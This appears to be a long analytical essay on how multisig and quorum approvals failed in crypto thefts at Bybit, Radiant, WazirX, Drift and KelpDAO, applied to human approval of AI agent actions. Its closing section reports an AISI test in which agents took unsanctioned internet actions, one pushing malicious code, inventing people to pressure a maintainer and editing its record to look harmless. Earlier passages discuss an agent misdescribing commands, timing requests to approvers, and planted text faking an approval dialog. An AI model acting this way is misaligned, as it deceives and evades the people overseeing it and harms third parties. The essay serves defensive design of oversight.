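|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 66% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

*Chance that a false request gets approved.*

When signers rarely check, the extra signatures add almost no safety. When half of them would notice, safety depends mostly on how the company responds to an objection. If it treats the objection as an alarm, three approvers are four times as safe as one. If it treats the objection as a glitch and asks somebody else, the quorum is less safe than a single approver.

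The assumption of independence is also too optimistic. All the signers had to interpret the same kind of unreadable data, and the second and third could see that a colleague had already signed. A signer who had doubts would probably have compared the device's display with the website, found a sensible explanation on the website, and approved.

### Two earlier cases

Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending platform, lost about $50 million in October 2024. The attackers needed signatures from three of eleven possible signers, according to Halborn's *The Radiant Capital Hack*. The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen* quotes the company as saying that the three developers worked in different places and used hardware wallets. Malware on their computers displayed legitimate transactions while the hardware wallets signed different ones. Crowdfund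 Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses* recounts that the malware arrived in a file from someone posing as a former contractor, and that the first recipient forwarded the file to colleagues for feedback. Working in different places therefore did little to make the signers independent. The developers saw some error messages, but nobody treated them as a warning because failed transactions were common. Each retry gave the attackers another chance to collect a signature. The thieves who later stole from the trading platform Drift also used signatures they had gathered in advance.

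WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $235 million in July 2024 from a wallet that required four signatures out of six. WazirX staff held five keys and its wallet supplier, Liminal, held the sixth. Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* explains that its key signed automatically once three valid client signatures had arrived, so the attackers had to deceive only three people. The two companies still dispute who was at fault. WazirX, quoted by PYMNTS, blamed a mismatch between Liminal's interface and what the signers signed, while Liminal blamed three compromised WazirX devices. The security firm Mandiant, which WazirX hired, found no evidence of compromise on the three laptops, according to Inc42's *Forensic Probe Reveals WazirX’s Systems & Laptops Not Compromised*. The accounting firm Grant Thornton, which Liminal hired, found no evidence of compromise in Liminal's systems. The case is good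 evidence that signers can approve a request they did not see, but it doesn't show where the false display came from, because each investigator cleared its own client.

### Checking the request on another machine

In *The Bybit Incident*, Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) argue that companies should validate each transaction through several independent channels. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* gives a more specific procedure based on a hash, a short string calculated from the full request that changes if any part of the request changes. The signer calculates the hash of the intended transfer on a separate, secured workstation with separate software, then compares it with the hash on the signing device.

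This comparison would probably have exposed the Bybit attack. The workstation would have calculated a hash for the ordinary transfer, the device would have shown one for the substituted request, and the two would not have matched. A signer can see the mismatch without understanding the request. But the comparison has to include what the device is about to sign. Before signing, Radiant's developers simulated their transactions in a service that predicts a transaction's effects. They saw nothing wrong, probably because they were simulating the harmless version on their screens.

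Trail of Bits itself later raised the main objection to procedures of this kind. Its *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) concedes that typical users cannot interpret the low-level data they sign, estimates that a rigorous check across several devices takes several minutes per transaction, and doubts that more than a few people routinely do it. The objection is convincing for someone exchanging a few hundred dollars of cryptocurrency, but weaker for an exchange moving its reserves, which can have each signer spend several minutes checking. The greater danger for a company may be that people who have seen a hundred matching hashes compare only the first few characters.

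Livaja (2025), in *bybit incident report and mitigating controls*, recommends that companies sign large transactions offline, on a stripped-down computer, without using a browser. Livaja's firm, Distrust, develops tools for this, but when the article appeared its signing software did not yet support Ethereum, the blockchain that Bybit's wallet used. Livaja also warns that software for managing computers remotely creates a single point of failure. After the Radiant theft, Safe advised using signing devices from different manufacturers, according to ChainCatcher's *Safe responds to the blind signature security incident and recommends multi-device signing*. This protects against a fault in one maker's product, but it would not have helped Bybit much, because every device would have received the substituted request from the same website and shown it in much the same unreadable form.

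### Devices that show the action

If people cannot read the data, the signing device could translate it for them. In *DeFi Can't Move Forward Without Clear Signing*, Guillemet (2024) called blind signing the default in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain). Guillemet is technology chief at Ledger, which sells signing devices and so has an interest in the remedy, but Trail of Bits reached a similar view.

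Devices can already decode the simplest transactions, but they lack the information to interpret most others. Under a proposed standard, EIP-7730, the developer of a service supplies a file that the device uses to interpret the service's requests. In Trail of Bits' example, the device translates four technical values into an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 USDC, with an expiry date. Because the translation happens on the device, malware on the laptop cannot change it without breaking into the device.

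The translation is accurate only if the file is. In August 2025, Ledger ran the registry of files and its security team reviewed each submission. A signer who relied on the device therefore also relied on the developer and the reviewers, and a bad file that passed review would mislead every signer at once. This is still a better position than Bybit's, because outsiders can take their time inspecting a public file, whereas the code on Safe's website changed without notice and then changed back.

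A correct label may also mislead signers about what a request does. Rivas and colleagues found that the substituted request at Bybit imitated an ordinary token transfer with an amount of zero. A device that translated only the operation's name might have shown a harmless transfer of zero tokens. EIP-7730 files reduce this risk by naming the contracts they describe, so a contract written by the attackers would have had no approved description. The signers would then have needed a firm rule to refuse any request the device could not explain.

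### Wallets that can do less

Bybit mainly needed its cold wallet to send funds to its other wallets. The wallet's contract could do far more, including running code from any other program. Rivas and colleagues argue that a contract built for Bybit's needs could have allowed only transfers, which would have removed the function the attackers used and made the remaining requests easy to display. Trail of Bits recommends disabling that function or making a signature valid only for one specific program. It adds that the contract could also limit where funds go or delay transfers with a timelock.

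These restrictions protect the wallet even if every signer is deceived, because the executor refuses the action regardless of how many people approve it. But they make the wallet less flexible. Bybit had used the dangerous function in January for a legitimate transfer of another token, so a narrower wallet would have needed a different way to make that transfer. Restrictions also have to cover changes to the wallet itself. WazirX had a list of approved destination addresses, but it says the attackers used the false request to take control of the wallet.

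Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. At Bybit the attackers submitted the signed request to the blockchain themselves, so such a service could have stopped them only if the contract required the service's approval. Liminal's key at WazirX was roughly that kind of control, and Liminal still signed the malicious transaction. Liminal said the fields its system checked against policy contained legitimate transaction details. An automatic check can be deceived in the same way as a human signer if it examines a description of the action instead of the action itself.

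Bybit's later changes only partly address the deception. In *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), Bybit announced that security experts would supervise the whole authorisation procedure, and that it had adopted divided keys and specialised hardware to protect them. These key protections make keys harder to steal, but nobody had stolen Bybit's keys. Supervision could help if the supervisors check the request through a separate channel.

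### Tying the approval to what the payer saw

An EU regulation on customer authentication (Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389) addresses this problem for remote electronic payments. Since 2019, it has required payment providers to show the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to that amount and payee, and changing either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering.

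Bybit's signatures already met this rule's requirement for the code, since each was valid for only one exact request. Schrock's draft standard for AI agents also ties each approval to one action, using a hash of that action. Bybit's process failed before the signing, because the signers had never properly seen the request. Binding an approval to exact content is useful only if the approver sees that content, which is why the European rule also covers the display.

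The rule works well for payments because two facts, the amount and the payee, describe most of what can go wrong. Those facts would not have been enough at Bybit, where the harmful request transferred nothing. Anyone who applies the rule to other actions has to decide which facts the approver must see. For deleting a database, these would include at least which database it is and whether the deletion is reversible.

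### An agent that writes its own approval summary

Suppose the agent in the 2-of-5 quorum example writes "Delete the old copy of the customer database" and attaches a command that deletes the live one. If the engineers approve based on that sentence, they are in the same position as Bybit's signers, except that the thieves spent 17 days breaking in and the agent did not have to break in. Researchers at the security firm Checkmarx have also shown that an outsider can falsify an AI coding tool's approval dialog by planting text.

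The published remedies for wallets apply fairly directly to AI approvals. A program that the agent cannot modify would generate the description from the command, and the approval would be valid only for that command. The engineers could still read the agent's explanation, but they would treat it as a claim by an interested party. The executor would accept only a short list of operations, which would not include changing the list or the approval rules.

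The objection that signers cannot read low-level data is stronger for AI agents than for wallets. A transfer has a few fields, but an agent may propose a script of several hundred lines whose effect depends on the state of the machines it runs on. No device can reliably summarize such a script in one sentence. The company could restrict the agent to operations that people can understand, such as deleting one named database, but this would remove some of the flexibility that made the agent useful.

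An accurate display also leaves the agent's reasons unchecked. The agent could propose deleting the live database because a newer copy has replaced it, and the description would match the command even if no newer copy existed. At least one engineer would have to look for the copy without relying on the agent's report. Similarly, the verifier at KelpDAO honestly confirmed false information that thieves had fed it.

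## Drift: approvals won by acquaintance and used later

Drift is a platform on the Solana blockchain where customers deposit funds to trade derivatives, borrow and lend. The thieves who robbed it collected signatures in advance, unlike those at Bybit, who used theirs immediately. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could replace the platform's administrator, and the change took effect at once, with no timelock. By 30 March 2026 the thieves apparently had approvals from two members, and on 1 April they used them to take over the platform.

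The first estimates put the loss at about $285 million. An itemised list that Drift published later comes to $295.7 million.

### Six months of acquaintance

Drift gave a preliminary account of the approach within days of the theft. In autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm met some of Drift's contributors, the people who build and run the platform, at a large cryptocurrency conference. They set up a group chat and spent months discussing trading strategies. Between December and January they opened an investment vault on Drift, attended several working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. In February and March they met contributors in person again. By then they were familiar business partners, and their work histories had stood up to checking. Nobody found it odd when they shared links to software they said they were building.

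Drift suspects that this software gave the group access to Drift contributors' devices. One contributor may have been compromised after copying a code repository from the group, and another downloaded what the group called its wallet app. The group's chats and the malicious software disappeared just as the theft took place.

Drift at first believed, with "medium-high confidence", that the thieves were the North Korean group behind the Radiant theft. In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant had conclusively attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC6862, which has ties to other groups that carried out similar attacks.

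### From the first preparations to the theft

*Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BlockSec, reconstructs the final weeks from the public ledger and Drift's first statement. The time of the pause comes from Drift's later recovery plan.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attacker starts to create a worthless token, and over the following weeks trades it back and forth to give it a price history near $1. |
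| 23 March | Four accounts for non-expiring approvals appear on the ledger. Two have links to council members, and the attacker controls the other two. |
| 27 March | Drift moves the council to a new multisig because a member is changing. Approvals given for the old one become void. |
| 30 March | Another account for non-expiring approvals appears, with a link to a member of the new council. |
| 1 April, about 16:05 UTC | A minute after Drift makes a legitimate test withdrawal, the attacker submits two transactions and becomes the platform's administrator. |
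| Soon afterwards | The attacker makes 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. |
| 1 April, 18:31 UTC | Drift pauses the platform. |

As at Bybit, the approved request handed over control rather than moving money. It gave the attacker the administrator's powers, so the attacker needed no further approvals. The attacker then made the worthless token acceptable as collateral, set a very high price for it, raised the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against the token. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* estimates that at least 20 other services that had invested through Drift lost more than $22 million in total.

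### Consent on one day, effect on another

An ordinary Solana transaction has to cite a recent block. OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) explains that the network rejects the transaction once that block is too old, usually after 60 to 90 seconds. A signer who approves the wrong thing is therefore at risk only briefly, because an attacker can't use the signature after that.

Solana also offers a feature called a durable nonce, which replaces the reference to a recent block with a value stored in a special account. The signature then stays valid until somebody changes that value, so whoever holds the signed approval can decide when to use it. According to BlockSec, a signer who has second thoughts cannot withdraw the approval unless whoever has authority over the account changes the value.

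The feature has a legitimate purpose. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces*, a design document for Solana's software, explains that companies holding assets for others often need more than two minutes to sign a transaction. Solana's *Durable Nonces*, a lesson for developers, recommends the feature for multisigs in which one party signs and the others confirm later.

Approvals that never lapse let an attacker deceive the members of a quorum one at a time. Suppose an action needs approval from two of five members, and each day for 30 days an attacker has a 1% chance of getting a false approval from each member, independently of the others. If approvals lapse after a day, the attacker has to deceive at least two members on the same day. The chance of that is about 0.1% on any one day, or 2.9% over the 30 days. If approvals never lapse, each member has a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, chance of having given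 a false approval by the end of the period, and the chance that at least two have done so is 39%.

| Rule | Approvals lapse after a day | Approvals never lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2.9% | 39% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.03% | 11% |
| 5-of-9 | under 0.0001% | 5.7% |

*Chance that an attacker collects enough false approvals within 30 days.*

A 5-of-9 quorum with permanent approvals is about twice as likely to fail as a 2-of-5 quorum whose approvals expire daily. The table overstates the benefit of expiry, though, because a capable attacker would try to deceive several members on the same day. Expiry would not have prevented the Bybit theft, for example.

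Non-expiring signatures also let the thieves hide the approvals from the rest of the council. In the wallet software Drift used, members normally approve a proposal that is already on the ledger, where colleagues can see it. The thieves instead created the proposal and added one approval in a single transaction, then added the other approval and executed the proposal in a second. According to BlockSec, the two transactions were four slots apart, or about two seconds, so the other three members had no time to object.

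### Why a new council did not help

The change of 27 March voided the approvals the thieves had already collected, but three days later they seem to have had enough again. The new council had the same 2-of-5 threshold and no timelock, and its members could still give approvals that never expired.

The security vendor Blockaid reports that only one of the five members carried over from the old council. If so, at least one of the two approvals used on 1 April came from a member who had joined less than a week earlier. BlockSec suggests that the handover may have helped the thieves, because members expect unusual administrative requests during a handover and are more likely to approve them. That is plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

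Range, another vendor, claims that the old arrangement had a delay on administrative actions, typically 24 to 72 hours, and that the changeover removed it. Drift's own reports do not mention this. If Range is right, the changeover set the thieves back three days but also removed the one safeguard that could have exposed them.

### How the two members were misled

The ledger shows that the takeover used two valid approvals that the thieves had obtained beforehand. The rest is largely inference. Cyfrin, a security firm, quotes Drift's explanation that the thieves got the approvals "likely through targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation". BlockSec concludes that the members' keys stayed safe and the members signed misleading requests, but the research firm Four Pillars writes of "compromised admin keys".

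BlockSec's reading fits the evidence better. According to Cyfrin, Drift's team confirmed that all the signers used cold wallets, which makes it less likely that someone copied the keys. But nobody has published the requests the council members saw. Drift has not disclosed whether the two contributors with suspect software on their devices were on the council, and its June report on Mandiant's investigation names the attackers but does not explain the approvals.

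The link between the acquaintance and the approvals is therefore also an inference, though a reasonable one. The thieves may have used their standing to get malware onto a member's computer, which then showed a harmless request in place of the real one, as at Radiant, or they may have persuaded a member to approve something that looked routine. There is no public evidence that anybody approved a request because they liked or trusted the person asking.

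### Approvals that lapse

OtterSec had warned of this danger 13 months earlier, the day after the Bybit theft, when it pointed out that an attacker could collect non-expiring signatures and use them at any later time. It also gave a procedure for signers who cannot see what they are signing. They first check the ledger to make sure none of them has an account for non-expiring approvals. Then one member signs and submits the transaction, and everyone waits two minutes for any other signature from that member to lapse. If nothing unexpected appears on the ledger, the next member signs.

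The first step would probably have raised an alarm at Drift, because the accounts linked to council members were on the public ledger from 23 March, nine days before the theft. Drift has since decided to disable non-expiring signatures for all its signers. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that the signer can revoke.

Solana may remove durable nonces. A draft proposal of 5 November 2026 would require every transaction to cite a recent block, from 5 May 2027 at the earliest. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) presents the proposal as a response to the theft, but according to *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026), the stated reason is to simplify the rules for the software that checks transactions. Exchanges and custodians that sign offline would have to change how they work.

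People in different time zones can approve the same request under a 90-second limit if the wallet records each approval on the ledger as it arrives. The recorded approvals then need a separate time limit, long enough for members to confer. If that limit is too short, legitimate requests will fail and members will get used to approving the same thing repeatedly, which makes it easier to get a false request approved.

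### A delay, and somebody who can cancel

BlockSec argues that a timelock would have given Drift time to find and block the transfer of control. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, recommends delays of 24, 48 or 72 hours. Drift paused the platform nearly two and a half hours after the takeover. The theft took minutes, so the pause came too late, but it would have stopped a theft that had to wait a day. As with Ronin's seven-day wait, the delay helps only if somebody is watching. Drift's plan therefore includes real-time alerts, and it requires both the timelocks and the new multisig to be in place before the platform reopens.

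A delay at another service, the Wormhole bridge, did catch a small part of the stolen funds. The bridge held two of the thieves' transfers until late July, according to Drift's recovery plan. At the prices in Drift's list of losses, the two transfers were worth about $5.3 million, or 1.8% of the total.

At Drift, the three members who had not been deceived would have had to do the cancelling. If cancelling had required two votes, two of those three would have had to notice the request in time and agree to stop it. If each had a 50% chance of noticing in time, that would succeed half the time. If any one member could cancel, it would succeed 87.5% of the time. However, a single careless or malicious member could then hold up legitimate changes indefinitely. That would lose time, but the wrongful approval at Drift lost $295 million.

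The main drawback of a timelock is slower response in an emergency. If one of Drift's price sources failed, the council might have to wait a day to replace it while traders exploited the wrong price. Drift plans to delay only sensitive operations. Being able to pause the platform immediately also helps, but customers cannot reach their money during a pause, and if the repair has to wait 48 hours, so do they.

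### Changing the rules of the quorum

Approving a new administrator at Drift permitted everything that administrator could do, including removing the limits meant to contain a theft, whereas approving a withdrawal permits only one withdrawal. The same two votes were enough to approve the administrator. BlockSec recommends higher thresholds where approvals can stay valid after signing, and Crowell & Moring recommend a majority, such as three of five or four of seven. Ronin had gone further after its own theft by putting a separate group in charge of changes to its validators and thresholds.

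The delay is one of these rules. If two members can shorten it to zero with immediate effect, an attacker who has deceived two members can remove the delay and then take control. If Range's claim about the changeover is true, the same weakness arose there by accident.

Stricter rules for changing the council also make it harder to remove a member whose device has been compromised. Drift removed the compromised wallets after the theft. If membership changes had carried a 48-hour delay, those wallets would have kept their votes for two more days, when the power to cancel would have mattered most.

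Drift also plans to reveal its signers' identities only to people who need to know them. This makes it harder for attackers to work out whom to befriend, but it also makes it harder for customers to check that different people control the keys. The lack of such separation was the problem at Ronin and Multichain.

### An agent that works with its approvers every day

Suppose the agent that maintains the company's databases has worked with the five engineers for a year and has made hundreds of sound requests. The Drift thieves spent six months and more than $1 million to become familiar and trusted, while the agent becomes familiar and trusted by doing its job. Its record is good evidence that the next routine request is sound, but weaker evidence about a rare, irreversible one, since the fake trading firm's conduct also looked normal until the theft.

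The agent also chooses when to ask, and it may know who is on duty and who is new to the group. If approvals never lapsed, it could get one from an engineer in March and another in June, with a different explanation each time, and delete the database in August. An executor that rejects old approvals prevents this and also protects against honest mistakes. An engineer might approve the deletion on Monday because the newer copy is complete, but that copy might be corrupt by Thursday.

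A timelock limits the agent's control over timing less than it seems to, because the agent can submit the request just before a long holiday. Counting the delay in working hours would fix this, but some legitimate requests would then wait most of a week. Replacing the engineers would help less against the agent than against outsiders, because the agent would start working with the new engineers the next morning.

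The company has much more control over its agent than Drift had over a supposed trading firm. It can decide whom the agent may contact and can shut the agent down. The thieves' chats with Drift's contributors vanished during the theft, but the company can store every message its agent sends to an approver in a log the agent cannot alter. An engineer asked for the second approval could then read what the agent had told the first approver.

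## KelpDAO: a verifier that was fed false information

On 18 April 2026, seventeen days after the Drift theft, thieves took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from a bridge belonging to KelpDAO, which issues rsETH against deposits of ether. The bridge released the tokens because its only verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, wrongly attested that a matching transfer had taken place on another blockchain. The verifier checked the other blockchain before signing, but the servers it consulted returned false data. The thieves had not stolen the verifier's keys, and they did not swap the request after the check, as the thieves at Bybit had.

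### How the false transfer got through

LayerZero carries messages between blockchains. Each application using it chooses which verifiers must confirm a message and can require several. A verifier reads the blockchain a message came from through nodes, which are servers that answer queries about what a blockchain contains.

LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to 6 March, when someone tricked a developer who maintained the company's nodes into downloading malicious code. From 30 March the intruders used the developer's login sessions to explore the company's systems, and by 18 April they had altered two of its nodes. LayerZero's verifier also used nodes run by an outside provider. The intruders flooded the provider's nodes with traffic until the verifier could no longer use them and fell back on the two altered nodes. The intruders obtained the tokens 65 minutes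 after the flooding began.

According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), its monitoring raised no alarm because the altered nodes sent false data only to the verifier and correct data to every other machine that queried them. Comparing the data received by the verifier and the monitoring system would have exposed the fraud, and LayerZero is now building such a comparison. KelpDAO says that it had to alert LayerZero to the theft, and that the verifier had signed two more forged messages, worth over $100 million, before KelpDAO paused its contracts and blocked the messages.

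The verifier had its own quorum, a committee of servers that each read the other blockchain and signed with a separate key. Its contract required a set number of those signatures. The extra signatures added no protection because the signing service was reading only the two altered nodes. Runtime Verification, a security firm, described the funds as sitting "behind a single key", but adding keys to the same committee would only have produced more signatures on the same false message.

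In its first statement, LayerZero called the two nodes independent because they ran on separate clusters of machines with no direct connection. They were also in different regions. But the intruders could reach both through one developer's sessions, so the two nodes, like the four validators at Sky Mavis, had little independence in practice.

The outside provider should have supplied the missing independence. But LayerZero had set up the verifier to keep working when one of its sources failed, and each failure leaves one fewer source to check the others against. The thieves could therefore get past the outside provider by taking it offline, which is usually much easier than breaking in. If the verifier had stopped signing until the provider was back, legitimate transfers would have been delayed, but the theft would probably have failed.

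### Whether KelpDAO lowered the setting

LayerZero Labs states in its full report that KelpDAO had required two verifiers before changing the setting to one, but gives no date for the change. The wording of 金融界's *2.92 亿美元血案* (2026) suggests that KelpDAO made the change around the time of the theft, but the incident report does not support that timing.

Older evidence makes a last-minute change less likely. *rsETH (Arbitrum and Base) technical analysis*, a review for the lending platform Aave, found that KelpDAO used LayerZero's verifier and suggested adding others. The review appears to date from early 2025, since LlamaRisk, a risk adviser that assessed the same proposal, used prices from 27 January of that year. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LayerZero's settings are separate for each pair of blockchains and the review covered only two of KelpDAO's links. KelpDAO could also have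 added a verifier after the review and removed it later.

KelpDAO has given a different account from the start, saying in a 20 April statement reported by Unchained that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. A LayerZero spokesperson replied in CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026) that KelpDAO had deployed several verifiers and then manually reduced them to one. According to Unchained, the researcher known as banteg could not prove which setting KelpDAO first used, but observed that LayerZero's statement criticised LayerZero's own default.

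The evidence best supports LayerZero's claim that KelpDAO lowered the setting, though LayerZero has not said when. LayerZero has an obvious interest in saying this, but it made the claim in a detailed report with contributions from two outside security firms, and the blockchain should hold a record of any such change.

The report also identifies the account that could change the setting. It was an ordinary account with one private key, whereas Aave's reviewers had found that a wallet requiring three of six signatures controlled KelpDAO's bridge contract. Unless KelpDAO had divided the key among several people, one person could decide how many verifiers the bridge used. Under the earlier two-verifier rule, that person could have removed either verifier or replaced both, so the effective threshold would have been one. LayerZero now advises applications to require several independent signers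 for such changes.

### Who was responsible for it

In its first statement, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for choosing one verifier despite advice to use more. KelpDAO replied in a memo on 5 May that LayerZero staff had reviewed its settings in eight discussions over two and a half years without warning of a serious risk. KelpDAO published a screenshot of a LayerZero employee writing "No problem on using defaults". CoinDesk could not authenticate the message. Even if it is genuine, it approves the defaults without specifying a number of verifiers, and the two companies disagree about what the defaults were.

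LayerZero's documentation gives KelpDAO some support. CoinDesk found that the quick-start guide and the official example both listed LayerZero's verifier as the only required one. LayerZero says such templates point to a dummy verifier that rejects every message until the developer chooses real ones. But if the templates were meant to push developers towards several verifiers, they often failed. yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* that, of 2,665 active contracts on LayerZero, about 47% required one verifier, 45% two and only about 5% three or more.

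On 8 May LayerZero (2026) admitted that it had made a mistake by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. "We didn't police what our DVN [verifier] was securing," it wrote. The company still holds that applications should choose their own settings.

KelpDAO could have prevented the theft by requiring a second verifier, and LayerZero could have prevented it by declining to be the only one. Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher who had audited LayerZero, said that the company had rejected a report describing the same pattern of attack because the attack would have to defeat all of an application's verifiers. KelpDAO had only one verifier, which Aave's reviewers noticed, but they mentioned it under miscellaneous aspects and found no major obstacle to accepting rsETH. After the theft, Aave faced between $124 million and $230 million in bad debt, according to The Block's *LayerZero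 issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026).

OpenZeppelin, a security firm, points out that none of the code reviews and audits the project had commissioned covered the setting. A company that puts its AI agent under a quorum could leave the same gap. The vendor might ship the approval software with one required approver and expect customers to raise the number, while the customer assumes the vendor chose a sensible value. An auditor who checks only that the software enforces its settings would find nothing wrong.

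LayerZero responded by refusing to sign wherever its verifier is the only one required. The engineers in the 2-of-5 example could likewise refuse to approve a database deletion that needs only their own approval. This would expose a lowered threshold the first time someone tried to use it.

### What more verifiers would add

A second verifier with its own nodes would very probably have stopped this theft, because the intruders had altered only LayerZero's nodes. The benefit of adding more verifiers depends on where each one gets its data.

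If all the verifiers read the same source, the quorum fails at least as often as that source does, whatever k is. Suppose a source gives false answers with probability q = 5%, and each verifier also fails independently with probability 10%. With one shared source, the quorum's failure rate can't fall below 5%. If the verifiers are split between two sources, both groups have to fail, so the minimum drops to q², or 0.25%. If each verifier has its own source, there is no such minimum.

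| Verifiers, all required | One shared source | Two sources between them | A source each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.86% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.30% | 0.006% |

*Chance that a false message gets through. With a single verifier it is 14.5%.*

Five verifiers that share two data sources are no safer than three that each have their own. Anyone choosing verifiers would therefore do well to check which nodes they read before considering how many there are. This also applies to KelpDAO's remedy, a move to a Chainlink service in which 16 independent operators validate each transfer, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit* (2026). If many of the 16 bought their data from the same provider, the move would add much less safety than one would expect from 16 operators.

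KelpDAO questioned whether LayerZero's verifiers are separate, alleging in a memo that many of the same addresses had administrator rights over both LayerZero's verifier and one run by another company, Nethermind. CoinDesk had not verified this. LayerZero did not answer the allegation directly, but three days later it said that verifiers may share a service that delivers their signatures, and that this has no effect on trust. According to the full report, an administrator can delay messages or take fees, but cannot forge an attestation or change the list of signers. If that is right, the overlap could let one outage hold up both verifiers, but would not help a thief forge a message. This does not show whether the two verifiers read the same nodes, which matters more for theft.

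LayerZero now recommends at least two verifiers and preferably three to five. It is changing its default settings to five verifiers, all of which must agree, or three where no more are available. Its own verifier now needs agreement among several data sources, spread across different providers, hosting environments and regions. LayerZero is also writing a second version of the verifier's software, so that one bug is less likely to affect both versions.

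Another issuer, ether.fi, fixed its own list of four verifiers and required all four to approve, so a change in LayerZero's defaults could no longer alter its quorum. Requiring unanimity blocks more requests. If each verifier is offline 1% of the time, a five-out-of-five rule stalls 4.9% of the time. For a bridge, such stalls are mostly a nuisance, and flooding a verifier with traffic causes a delay instead of helping a theft. The new minimum is also impossible to meet on some blockchains. In early May, LayerZero's documentation still listed its own verifier as the only one available on at least two.

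### When the agent supplies all the evidence

Suppose the agent asks to delete the old database because a newer copy has replaced it, and the engineers check the claim themselves. One reads the log of the copying process, another looks at the test results and a third checks a dashboard that compares the two databases. These checks aren't independent, because the agent did the copying, wrote the log, ran the tests and set up the dashboard. Like LayerZero's signing servers, the engineers each check carefully but rely on sources that a single party controls.

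This can go wrong even if the agent is honest. If its copying script skipped a table of customer refunds, a test based on the script's list of tables would skip it too. Every table on the list would match, and all five engineers could approve the deletion in good faith. As 金融界's article on agents that control funds says, a valid signature shows that somebody used the authorised route, but does not guarantee that the agent's data were reliable.

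Separate evidence must come from a source the agent cannot change and should not inherit the agent's mistakes. An engineer could look up twenty recent refunds from the payment processor's records in the new copy, using a login the agent does not control. Network equipment that the agent cannot configure could show whether any program still connects to the old database. A second log server would add nothing if the agent administers both, just as a second node in another region added nothing at LayerZero.

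One such check can prevent more wrongful approvals than several extra approvers can. Suppose the agent's evidence is wrong in 5% of its deletion requests, and engineers who see only that evidence always accept it. Then 5% of the requests are wrongly approved, whether the rule requires two approvals or five. If one required approver uses a separate source that reveals the error 80% of the time, the figure falls to 1%.

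A plain 2-of-5 rule does not guarantee that benefit, because both approvals might come from engineers who read only the agent's report. LayerZero lets an application make particular verifiers compulsory and count others towards a threshold, and it suggests that each application run its own compulsory verifier. The company could likewise require one of the two approvals to come from someone who has checked the separate evidence. It would need at least two people able to do this, so that deletions could continue when one was on holiday. If the payment processor's records were unavailable, the request would have to wait, because relying on the agent's log instead would repeat LayerZero's mistake.

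As a further precaution, each signer of the wallet that controls LayerZero's default settings has written a program that looks for suspicious transactions, and keeps its criteria secret from the company and the other signers. An agent that has worked with the same engineers for a year may know which records they usually consult, but it would find it harder to prepare evidence for checks it has never seen. The secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether the checks are any good.

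## The UK AI Security Institute incident: an AI agent that pressed a human reviewer to approve its code

People deceived the approvers at Bybit and Drift. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a human reviewer into approving its code during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI models. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent proposed malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, refused.

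### What AISI disclosed

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. Each run gave an agent a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

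Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. These rates are rough because one agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the 19 actions, and the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

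The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. On the last morning, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. It had no system built to monitor the agents as they worked.

When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

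### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In Anthropic's view, this error made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

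The error only partly explains why agents overstepped, because some did so even with the instructions they needed. Impossible tasks and faulty instructions are also common in ordinary work, so a company could easily put its own agent in the same position.

AISI stressed that the public cannot get these models in the configurations it tested. However, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its more widely available model, Fable 5.

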